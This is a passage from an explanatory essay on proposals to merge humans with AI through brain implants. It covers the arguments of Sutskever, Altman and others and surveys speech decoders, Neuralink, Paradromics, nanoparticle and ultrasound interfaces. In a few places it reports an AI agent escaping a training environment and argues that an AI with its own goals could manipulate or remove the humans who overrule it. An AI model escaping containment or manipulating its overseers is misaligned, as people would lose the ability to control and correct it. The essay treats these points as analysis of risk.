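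Influence therefore matters more than wages. Sutskever imagines that everyone has a personal AI that earns money for them, represents them in politics and sends a short report on what it has done. The owner reads it and tells the AI to keep going. The AI is perfectly obedient, but the owner is "no longer a participant", which Sutskever calls a precarious place to be. His solution is for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", so that they understand whatever the AI understands. He says twice that he doesn't like this solution.

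This problem supports premise 2 better than the threat of hostile machines does, because it would remain even if developers succeeded in making AI obedient.

The argument from safety depends on the goals of AI systems. Altman's conflict between species arises only if the machines, like humans, aim to be dominant. McConaghy, who assumes less, compares people facing superintelligence to ants facing people, and points out that nobody can guarantee it would respect human rights. That is a good reason to worry, but it supports making AI safe at least as much as it supports merging. The comparison also applies to merged humans, who might treat everyone else as people treat ants. McConaghy's plan avoids this risk only if most people join.

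### Whether anything else would work better

McConaghy and Ball both reject halting AI development. McConaghy argues that a slowdown fails if even one developer defects, and he expects the United States and China to keep racing. He adds that governments might use safety as an excuse to extend their control. Ball points out that software costs nothing to copy, so to enforce a hard limit, governments would have to police its distribution everywhere, by force if necessary, or else take over or destroy the world's data centres.

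Since then, leading labs have slowed down a little. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI. According to Landymore, he said Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short and voluntary, so they hardly refute McConaghy, but they show that a lab can hold back without waiting for every rival to agree.

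Altman has also changed his emphasis. In 2017 he thought superhuman AI was certain unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that people should merge with it. By September 2026 he was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin notes that the proposal leaves out where the first threshold should be, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

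Enhancing people and limiting AI can work together. Altman says that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow", so better enhancement would allow more capable AI. A slowdown would also give brain research time that it doesn't have on McConaghy's timetable, so people who believe in merging have more reason than most to want AI to develop more slowly.

McConaghy's point about defection also counts against his own plan. niplav argues that once AI surpasses people at a task, the human becomes the slow part of any linked human-AI pair, and systems without a human may outcompete the pair. If nobody can stop developers from defecting from a pause, it is unclear who could stop them from leaving the human out.

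Making AI safe is the alternative that most weakens the case for merging. One participant in the online discussion *We have to Upgrade* says that it seems unwise to let an AI system read and write to human brains if people don't trust it, and that a system trying to help will already understand people very well through speech. In a comment on niplav's analysis, the researcher Carl Shulman likewise calls getting safe AI through brain interfaces superfluous, because it already requires a safe AI to link with.

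An advocate can answer that an implant need not contain an AI with aims of its own. It could extend working memory from about seven items to eleven, in one of niplav's examples, or let one researcher send another a complicated mental model without explaining it. People with such implants might be better at making AI safe. But the same implants would help researchers racing to make AI more capable, and niplav expects the two effects to cancel out unless safety researchers get the devices first.

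*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this answer further by arguing that nobody will need to solve the problem of giving a machine the right goals if enhanced or simulated human brains become superintelligent before any other AI does. A commenter replies that neither uploading nor good brain extensions are likely to arrive in time. AI progress over the past year has made that reply more convincing.

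Even so, safe AI might not solve Sutskever's problem. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People might be rich and safe under such a system but still have no real say in what it did.

The remaining alternative is to keep using AI as an outside tool. niplav thinks that most proposals for merging are a faster version of this, since a person at a keyboard can give an AI system feedback or inspect its workings just as someone with an implant can. The extra speed helps, but only by a fixed factor. If an implant makes people twice as fast at supervising AI, the advantage disappears when the AI becomes twice as fast too.

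An outside tool is probably good enough to keep people employed for as long as employment lasts. Ball allows that a breakthrough in user interface design might be all they need. Jim Rutt, who interviewed McConaghy, found it hard to picture himself wearing a large device on his face to send slow text messages. A tool looks less adequate for taking part in decisions, because reading a report about a decision is not the same as understanding it. But it isn't obvious that an implant would do better. The participant in *We have to Upgrade* suspects that people are limited by how fast they think, not how fast they communicate. If so, Neuralink++ would have to change thinking itself, which is much harder than speeding up communication.

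This leaves Ball's modest version, that people should try to merge because they may otherwise lose their primacy. It justifies some research on brain interfaces, but doesn't show that this research should get money that could go to other work on AI safety, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued brain-interface research for AI safety about one and a half times as highly as before, but still thought other approaches were more promising.

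### Whether merging would anchor AI in human purposes

Some advocates reply that merging is itself a way to make AI safe. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if an AI system is part of us, its motives will be tied to ours more strongly than if engineers had programmed them in. Strad presents this as an intuition and doubts whether connecting to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it.

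Musk's version starts from the brain, which he described in a 2019 interview quoted by Muskwiki as "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it". The monkey brain is the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the computer is the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. Although the cortex is smarter, Musk thinks it mostly works to satisfy the limbic system. An AI layer might serve both in the same way.

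The comparison is attractive because it gives a real case of something clever serving something simple. Dwarkesh Patel similarly suggested to Sutskever that the brainstem's control over the cortex might count as a success in alignment, which means giving an intelligent system the right goals. Sutskever replied that it is "really mysterious" how evolution did this. A craving for food can start from a smell. But almost everyone also cares whether other people think well of them, which no sensor detects. Engineers can't copy a method that nobody understands. The cortex also evolved with the rest of the brain, whereas an AI layer would arrive with whatever goals its training had given it.

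McConaghy relies on bandwidth instead. Developers already train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, and he thinks a fast enough link would similarly let each person's brain correct its own AI continuously. niplav considers a related scheme, in which the AI shows a linked person possible outcomes, reads from their brain how desirable each one seems, and works towards the ones they prefer. But brains probably don't store a clear list of ultimate goals, separate from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. A faster link would deliver more of these mixed signals without separating them.

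A more serious difficulty is that the AI can also influence the human. If the AI has goals of its own, it has a reason to remove a human who can overrule it, or to change their mind. As niplav points out, people evolved under some pressure to resist manipulation through speech, but under none to resist interference with their neurons. A link that only reads from the brain would avoid this danger, but it would also rule out Sutskever's solution, which depends on sending the AI's understanding into the person.

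Altman's own evidence shows software influencing people, when the argument for merging needs the reverse. He argued in 2017 that the merge had already begun because "our phones control us", social media feeds determine how people feel, and search engines decide what they think. He also said he had become extremely addicted to the internet. If this is an early merger, it tied Altman to the aims of software companies without tying their software to his.

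How the artificial part works may matter more than how fast the link is. In the passage quoted under niplav's analysis, Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that an extension built on the same principles as the brain, and integrated gradually, might leave a person's values roughly intact, while one that worked very differently could change them. Today's AI systems work very differently from brains. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report Nick Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over so many skills to unconscious modules that they would no longer experience anything, and that these people would outcompete those who refused.

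Even if the anchoring worked, the AI would serve human motives, which include greed, revenge and the wish to dominate. Vinge had this worry in 1993, and Naam's Su-Yong Shu illustrates it. niplav adds that people who suddenly became far more intelligent might grow "drunk with power", or fail to cope when their new insight overturned their picture of the world. Intelligence alone does not protect against these dangers, since most of the researchers racing to build dangerous AI are already very intelligent. If niplav is right, they lack something closer to wisdom.

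niplav still thinks that superintelligent humans would be less dangerous than superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. Most people love somebody and can be talked out of things, and an amplified person might keep some of that. This is a reason to prefer an amplified human to an AI whose goals nobody knows. It is not a reason to prefer one to an AI that developers had managed to make safe.

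## Brain implants: what they read, what they write and how fast

An implant's electrodes and software limit how closely it can connect a person to an AI system. The best implants now let people who have lost their speech hold conversations and keep a job. They do this by reading from the brain, which means recording its activity. Implants can also write to the brain by stimulating neurons with small electric currents. So far this has produced flashes of light and uneven changes in memory scores, and nobody has used it to put an idea into a person's head. Sutskever's hope that people will understand whatever their AI understands depends on writing to the brain.

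### From a firing neuron to a word

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron picks up each spike as a small change in voltage. A program called a decoder learns from examples which patterns of activity go with which sounds or movements, so nobody needs to know what a particular neuron's spikes mean.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a brain implant works from start to finish in one man. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and could no longer speak clearly. In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say a sentence, equipment samples the voltage at every electrode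 30,000 times a second. Software filters out slow waves and shared noise, then counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which usually means that a nearby neuron has fired. It also measures the signal's strength at the frequencies where this firing shows up. These two measurements from each of the 256 electrodes give 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 basic sounds of American English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sequence. Words appear on the screen while the man is still trying to speak. Once he stops, the software goes over the whole sentence again, and a large language model helps choose between candidate versions. This typically takes a little under two seconds. The decoder keeps training in the background because the signals drift from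 day to day.

The same electrodes can move a cursor. At first the man tried to move his right hand as if it held a mouse. A second decoder converted the resulting brain activity into a direction and speed every 10 milliseconds. To click, he tried to squeeze his fist. After a while he stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". Advocates of merging hope for this kind of fluency, but the link here carries only cursor movements and clicks.

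Card and colleagues' electrodes sit in an area that controls movements of the mouth and tongue, and their decoder picks up a sentence when the man tries to say it. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, distinguish plans for speech movements from the meanings behind them, which the brain represents more diffusely and in other areas. An implant in the movement area therefore has little access to a thought that its owner hasn't yet put into words. News reports nonetheless often describe such systems as reading thoughts, as Quintet (2026) does in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*.

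Some of the output also comes from the language model. Khajehnejad and colleagues see a trade-off between fluent text and text that stays faithful to the neural evidence. Card's participant rated one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as mostly correct. It is grammatical, and a listener could not tell which part was wrong. As the software gets better at filling gaps, its contribution becomes harder to separate from the speaker's.

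### How well people speak through an implant

Card's participant used the system at home for 19 months with no researchers present. He was connected for more than 3,800 hours, though the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that this total includes idle time. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. Before the implant, he managed 6.8 words per minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. Someone still has to spend about 20 minutes each day connecting him, and the equipment fills a cart.

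His best accuracy and his best speed come from different tests. He got more than 99 percent of words right when he repeated sentences from a screen and tried to voice them, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the sentences silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words per minute with 96.5 percent of the words right. At home there was no script to check against, so he rated each sentence himself. About 53 percent came out exactly right, he corrected another 13 percent, and 26 percent were mostly right, which by his standard meant that at least two thirds of the words were right.

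Neuralink released early figures from its speech trial, VOICE, in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8 percent of words wrong. The trial will enrol about six people, mainly to check safety over 12 months. But 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink has not disclosed whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether it had set the sentences in advance. These details matter because Card's participant ranged from 31 to 56 words per minute with a single implant.

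Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that produces text by decoding attempted finger movements on a keyboard rather than speech. The faster of its two users, who had a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words per minute.

Each row below gives one participant's result. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding*. The 2024 participant is the man who later used the system at home.

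| Result | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024, prompted | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, prompted, voiced | 125,000 | 30.6 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, prompted, silent | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Typing with attempted finger movements | any typed word | 22 | 1.6% |

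Accuracy has improved much more than speed. A team in San Francisco had already reached 78 words per minute in 2023, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, but a quarter of the words were wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words per minute, so a healthy person would communicate more slowly through any of these implants than by speaking.

The progress also comes from studies of very few people. Two 2025 studies listed in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reused earlier participants. Littlejohn and colleagues worked with the woman from the San Francisco study, and the other study was of Card's participant. Results may be worse in people who have other conditions or whose electrodes record from less informative neurons.

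### Counting in bits

Engineers cannot compare words per minute directly with cursor movements, so they convert both into an information rate, in bits per second. Suppose a screen shows 32 equally likely targets. Five yes-or-no choices, each halving the remaining targets, single out one of them, so a correct pick conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A person who makes one correct pick per second therefore conveys 5 bits per second.

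Mistakes lower the rate. *Translating neural signals to text using a Brain-Machine Interface* (2019) discusses the most common measure. If there are N options and the user picks correctly with probability P, each pick conveys

log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (N − 1)] bits.

With 32 targets and nine correct picks out of ten, each pick conveys about 4 bits instead of 5. The formula assumes that every option is equally likely and that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options.

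Language doesn't fit the first assumption because some words are more predictable than others. If all 125,000 words were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and Card's participant would have produced almost 16 bits per second at home, before accounting for errors. But one of his sentences began "can you turn on the air", and most people could guess the next word. Predictable words carry less information, so his true rate was lower. Two laboratories could publish very different figures for the same conversation if they made different assumptions about how predictable English is.

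### Noland Arbaugh and the slipping threads

Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. The implant sits in the skull and records brain activity through more than 1,000 electrodes on threads finer than a human hair (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*). Neuralink measured his speed by having him select targets on a grid with a cursor. It reported 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, which it called a world record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant, and 8.0 later (Neuralink, 2024).

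In the weeks after surgery, some of the threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain and his speed dropped, Neuralink acknowledged in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Arbaugh said about 85 percent of the threads had detached, which would leave nine or ten of the 64 working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Neuralink improved the software that turned the remaining signals into cursor movements, and he beat his earlier scores. By July 2024 he had reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15 percent of his electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*.

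About 150 electrodes were enough for a record, which suggests that the number of electrodes didn't limit him. Controlling a cursor takes only a direction, a speed and a click. Decoding speech takes more information, so losing most of an implant's threads would be more likely to hurt performance.

Gulf News' *Firm said it was working on new capabilities* reports that, for the second patient, Neuralink reduced the brain's movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Even so, most of that patient's electrodes were not working either, as Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* shows. Stiffer arrays have held up better. In Card's participant, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months.

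Musk said in 2024 that he expected Neuralink to beat the world record by orders of magnitude "in the years to come". That had not happened by January 2026, when Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that a participant named Nick scored over 10 bits per second in his first week. Able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, so the best users now match them on this one task. Nick also used the implant to feed himself with a robotic arm.

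Counts of Neuralink's patients differ mostly because the number keeps rising. Tesla North's article put the number at 21 in January 2026. In November the company spoke of "30+ participants", in an announcement quoted in Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company also said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed a pivotal trial for people with ALS. A pivotal trial is the large, late-stage trial a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, and the FDA has not approved it for sale.

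### Two hundred bits per second in a sheep

Neuralink's scores look low beside those of Paradromics, a competitor in Texas. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (2025), Paradromics researchers Sean Perkins, Michael Trumpis and colleagues report averages of 202 and 230 bits per second from two sheep. In *Think Fast*, the company advertises this as more than 20 times faster than the first reported performance of systems like Neuralink's.

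Researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of pure tones and recorded from 421 channels in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. The sheep did not control anything. A neural network used the recordings to predict which tone had been playing, and the score measures how much the predictions reveal about the tones. *SONIC*, the paper that introduces the test, treats the sheep's brain and the implant together as one noisy communication channel, with sound as the input and predictions as the output.

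Tones of about 10 milliseconds gave the highest rates. If they were played without gaps, the sheep heard 100 tones a second, so 200 bits per second is only two bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely tones apart. The rate was high because the tones came so quickly. In one demonstration, the company assigned each letter a sequence of five tones, played text to a sheep this way and recovered it from the animal's neurons at the pace of a skilled reader.

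In his test, Arbaugh had to find the target, decide how to move, steer the cursor, correct its path and click, and each step took time. His score measures how fast a person can express choices through the device, while the sheep's score measures how well a decoder can recover a signal that the experimenters already knew and had played to the animal. Sensory neurons respond to a tone within about 20 milliseconds, whether or not the animal has decided anything.

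To compare the hardware fairly, researchers would have to test a Neuralink implant in a sheep's auditory cortex, and to compare what users can do, they would need a person with a Paradromics implant to try Neuralink's grid. Elsewhere, Paradromics concedes that results on its test "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

In the sheep test, the rate rose as the researchers included more channels, so the number of electrodes limited the rate, unlike in Arbaugh's test. The rate stayed above 100 bits per second when they cut the total delay from 56 milliseconds to 11. Paradromics puts the information in transcribed human speech at about 40 bits per second, so the electrodes could in principle carry speech with capacity left over, which engineers could use to shorten delays and reduce errors. According to Paradromics, its first human participant, a Michigan woman with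 motor neuron disease, used the implant in September 2026 to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Whether anyone could fill a channel of 200 bits per second with deliberate choices depends on how fast people think, which better electrodes would not change.

### Flashes are easier to write than thoughts

Implants write to the brain by stimulating it. A computer selects which electrodes to activate, and each one passes a small current that makes the neurons around it fire. In the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, this produces a phosphene, a spot of light that the person sees without using their eyes.

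Surgeons have given three blind people a wireless implant that works this way, developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology over almost thirty years. Rush University Medical Center announced the third operation in October 2026. In *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, Laws (2026) reports that the implant's makers compare the vision it provides to looking through the holes of a colander. Users cannot recognize faces or read, and they still need a cane or a guide dog.

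Neuralink plans a similar device called Blindsight, which would turn camera images into pulses (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). In 2024 the FDA gave it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. As of December 4, 2026, the first operation had not yet taken place, though Musk had said it was close (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*).

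Phosphenes are crude, but they are easier to target than thoughts. The visual cortex is laid out roughly like a map of what a person sees, so stimulating a particular spot makes the patient see light in a particular place. The area that handles touch has a similar map of the body, and current in its hand region can feel like pressure on a finger. The patient can report where the flash or touch appeared, and engineers can adjust the current until the sensation appears where they want it.

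No such map exists for the idea that a company is about to go bankrupt. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the meanings of words as spread broadly across the cortex, and note that a single neuron can represent different things depending on context. An electrode also activates whatever cells lie near it, while a thought presumably needs some of those cells to fire and their neighbours to stay quiet. More electrodes would improve precision, but engineers would still have to know which pattern to produce.

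Finding the right pattern of brain activity is harder for writing than for reading. To train a speech decoder, researchers show someone a sentence, record the activity while they try to say it, and repeat this thousands of times. To write a new idea, they would need the pattern that the person's brain would produce if they already understood the idea. Memory implants avoid this problem by copying activity from the same brain or from a donor's. That would not work for an idea that only an AI system had understood, because no human brain would have produced the pattern to copy.

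Even the right pattern of stimulation might not make someone understand a proof. Someone who understands a proof can use it next week, explain it and notice when it doesn't apply, and these abilities seem to depend on lasting connections between neurons. A few seconds of stimulation might make a person feel that they understand the proof without giving them any of these abilities.

Naam's Nexus avoids all this by coating the neurons themselves, whereas real implants touch the brain at only a few hundred or a thousand points. Speech implants do not write to the brain, because they give the user no feedback through stimulation, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. If Card's participant uses his implant to ask a chatbot a question, he still has to read the answer on a screen, as anyone else would.

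### What implants have enhanced, and in whom

The best evidence for actual enhancement comes from the monkeys at Wake Forest and the rats that received a donor's neural patterns. In both cases, the researchers knew in advance which memory the animal needed.

The human memory trials involved people with epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures, so nobody had to undergo brain surgery just for the experiment. But epilepsy often damages memory, so an improvement in these patients may be a partial repair of that damage.

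Among people with recording implants, Nick's cursor score comes closest to above-normal ability. It is slightly better than the usual range for a mouse, but the test suits a cursor, and an able-bodied person can also type, talk and write with a pen.

Even for someone who is paralysed, an eye-tracking camera can be faster than an implant. Card and colleagues had their participant select squares on a screen using either his implant or a camera that followed his eyes and needed no surgery. The implant was faster when the squares were small, at 2.9 bits per second to the camera's 0.8, but the camera was faster when they were large, at 2.6 to 1.7.

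## Reaching the brain with nanoparticles and ultrasound

Healthy people have little reason to accept brain surgery for an implant that is slower than their own voice. McConaghy's plan needs millions or billions of users, so it needs a way to reach the brain without opening the skull. Chowdhry reports in *Subsense* (2026) that Tetiana Aleksandrova, who runs a start-up called Subsense, is working on one because she doesn't believe "millions of people are going to have brain surgery".

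In Naam's novels people get the interface by drinking a drug. A real version would have to get into the brain, settle beside the right neurons, draw power from outside and make those neurons fire. It would also have to detect when they fire on their own, send that data out through the skull, and do no harm for years. Researchers have managed several of these steps in mice, usually one or two at a time. They have made the least progress on detecting activity and sending the data out.

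### Getting in and finding the right place

Some very small particles get through the blood-brain barrier, but it is uncertain how many. In mice, delivery through the nose worked at least four times as well as injection into a vein, according to *Size-dependent intranasal administration of magnetoelectric nanoparticles for targeted brain localization*.

Particles that reach the brain still have to find the right part of it. In some of the best mouse experiments, researchers avoided both problems by injecting particles straight into the brain. *Wireless agents for brain recording and stimulation modalities* describes one in which a magnetic field then changed how the mice walked. Physics World reports that scientists at MIT also injected particles to stimulate two deep regions, one involved in reward and the other in movement. These injections are still surgery, so the experiments didn't test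 whether particles can get to the right place without it. Stepanov, Nacev and colleagues have been developing a way to give particles through the nose and then pull them to a chosen place with magnets.

Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, used living cells to carry light-powered discs into the brains of mice. The cells were monocytes, white blood cells that can cross the blood-brain barrier on their way to inflamed tissue. The researchers attached the discs, each 10 micrometres wide and about 200 nanometres thick, to monocytes and injected two million hybrids into a vein. Three days later, about 14,000 discs, or 0.7 percent, had lodged in the brain, mostly around a deep spot the researchers had inflamed beforehand. Almost no discs reached the brain when injected without monocytes, or in mice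 without the inflammation.

When the researchers shone pulses of near-infrared light at the brain, the discs stimulated nearby neurons. The target area then had 318 recently active cells per square millimetre, compared with 108 in mice that had the discs but got no light. The extra activity faded within a few tens of micrometres of the target's edge. By contrast, ordinary magnetic stimulation from outside the head activates tissue centimetres across, according to Nanowerk (2026).

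An injection that reaches the brain without surgery is a lot like a dose of Nexus, but this one depends on inflammation. That could suit people with a stroke or Alzheimer's disease. A healthy brain has no inflammation to attract the monocytes, and inflaming someone's speech area to improve it would make little sense. Yadav and colleagues suggest that other types of cell could carry discs to other targets. Enhancement would require finding cells that home in on particular healthy neurons.

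### Turning magnetism into electricity

A device this small has no room for a battery, so its energy has to come from outside the head. Light weakens quickly in tissue. Yadav and colleagues powered the discs through a whole mouse brain and skull, but together these are only about 6.5 millimetres thick. The middle of a human brain lies several centimetres down. Magnetic fields, however, pass through the skull and brain almost unchanged.

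*Magneto-Electric Nano-Particles for Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* (Yue, Guduru and colleagues, 2012) uses a computer simulation to study particles that convert magnetism into electricity. Each particle typically has a cobalt ferrite core, which changes shape slightly in a magnetic field. This strains the particle's barium titanate shell, which becomes electrically polarized under strain. An electromagnet outside the head can therefore create a small electric field beside a neuron, and if enough particles act together, the neuron fires.

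In *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface*, Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues (2026) estimate that in a magnetic field of about 0.1 tesla, one particle produces roughly 5,000 volts per centimetre across a neuron's membrane. A resting neuron already has about 70 millivolts across a membrane 5 nanometres thick, or 140,000 volts per centimetre, so one particle changes the field by about 4 percent. The particle also has to be almost touching the membrane, because ions in the surrounding fluid cancel its field within about a nanometre.

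Experiments on rat neurons in a dish are consistent with this. At 0.1 tesla the neurons barely fired, at 0.14 they fired in bursts, and at 0.17 they fired much more. Without particles, even the strongest field had no such effect. An alternating field could excite neurons, and a steady one could quiet them. Particle quality also mattered. An early generation changed the neurons' voltage only slightly, while a later one with better crystals made them fire.

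A later simulation predicts a weaker electrical effect from each particle. Bonato, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi‐Scale Computational Framework for Evaluating Wireless Neuromodulation Feasibility via Magnetoelectric Nanoparticles*, calculate about 0.2 millivolts on a particle's surface at 0.1 tesla, whereas the earlier estimate works out at about 2.5 millivolts across the membrane. They still expect fields strong enough to influence neurons in most of the tissue, but only with at least a milligram of particles per millilitre. At that concentration, a human brain of about 1.2 litres would need more than a gram of particles.

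Zhang and colleagues say this method is currently precise to a fraction of a millimetre, and they hope it will eventually reach single neurons. A patch of cortex half a millimetre across contains thousands of neurons, and those with particles on them would all receive much the same stimulation. This precision might be enough to calm a tremor, but it is much too coarse to send someone an idea.

### Reading is still mostly theory

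In principle the same particles can work in reverse. A firing neuron's electric field would strain the shell, which would strain the core and slightly change its magnetism. Sensors outside the head would detect the change. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 100 million particles, weighing about 10 nanograms in total, could produce a signal as strong as the natural magnetic field of the whole brain. This would let researchers follow activity in a single cubic millimetre of the brain.

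The calculation assumes that all the particles are anchored to neurons' membranes. Bok, Haber and colleagues (2022) also simulated this kind of recording in *In silico assessment of electrophysiological neuronal recordings mediated by magnetoelectric nanoparticles*. Zhang and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the particles, concede that recording with them "remains largely theoretical".

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had hoped to be much further along by now. Its *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) announced funding for six teams to build wearable interfaces for able-bodied soldiers. Some teams would keep everything outside the body, using light, sound, or magnetic and electric fields. Others would put temporary particles into the brain without surgery, or genetically alter neurons to make them sensitive to magnetic fields. The programme's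 manager, Al Emondi, expected AI and cyber operations to make some conflicts too fast for people to manage, and wanted commanders to "remain meaningfully involved", which resembles the argument for merging with machines.

The four-year programme was meant to reach human trials in its last phase. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* quotes one of the team leaders calling this "an aggressive timeline". A team led by the research organization Battelle chose magnetoelectric particles and reached the second of three phases in December 2020. Battelle (2020) lists the company Cellular Nanomed and the University of Miami among its partners, and researchers from both co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' paper. About three years after the programme was due to end, people close to the project still describe the reading half as theory.

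Small chips could overcome the problem of a faint signal by processing it where they detect it. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Nurmikko, 2026) reviews networks of silicon chips the size of a grain of sand, each with a wireless link and circuits for sensing or stimulating neurons. The chips need an efficient supply of power through the scalp and skull. They are also far too big to pass through the brain's smallest blood vessels, so they can't be delivered by a drink or an injection.

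### Subsense

Subsense wants to avoid the reading problem by using two kinds of particle, which users would inhale through the nose. One is magnetoelectric and stimulates neurons. The other scatters light differently near an electric field, and a helmet that shines light into the head would detect the difference, according to Neurotech Reports. But the skull and scalp also scatter light, and existing optical helmets blur activity over a centimetre or more, so the particles might make the signal stronger without making it much sharper.

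The company has described stimulating cells in the laboratory and reading neural signals (Pulse 2.0, *Subsense Expands Funding To $27 Million To Advance Non-Surgical Brain-Computer Interface Development*). It began its first animal studies in November 2025 (Webb, 2025, *Subsense Launches Animal Studies To Test Nonsurgical Nanoparticle Brain-Computer Interface*). By September 2026 it was working with live mice and moving towards larger animals. The two-way link for people and the cap are still plans, and the cap displayed that month was a mock-up that didn't work (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

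Kurzweil joined as an adviser at the same event. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said. He will advise on the company's long-term direction, but Subsense (2026) calls its immediate work "considerably earlier and more focused" than his predictions. Santa Cruz Works' *Subsense and the Quest to Read the Brain Without Surgery* lists Parkinson's disease and epilepsy among the company's first targets. Kurzweil's arrival is evidence of the company's ambitions, but it is little evidence that the particles work.

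### Listening to blood with ultrasound

Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain with nothing inserted into the tissue. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels bring them more blood. An ultrasound scanner sends in sound waves, which scatter off red blood cells, and uses the echoes to map where the flow has changed.

This method has good spatial detail but poor timing. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives its resolution as about 100 micrometres, a volume containing a few dozen neurons. A scanner can take a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood takes one or two seconds to respond. Someone speaking at an ordinary pace says two to five words in that time. Card and colleagues' speech decoder takes a new measurement every 20 milliseconds. Ultrasound might therefore suit slow changes such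 as mood or intention better than speech.

Bone also distorts and weakens the sound, so much of the best work has involved people or animals with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 the start-up Aleph published what it calls the first three-dimensional image of its kind of a living human brain's blood vessels through an intact skull (Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*). The image relied on microbubbles, tiny gas bubbles that show up well in ultrasound. The result is impressive, but a device that reads thoughts would also have to track changes in blood flow from moment to moment. Aleph argues that ultrasound is worth pursuing because it could cover far more of the brain than electrodes, and estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of it. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million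 in October 2026 for an ultrasound reader that needs no surgery.

### Merge Labs

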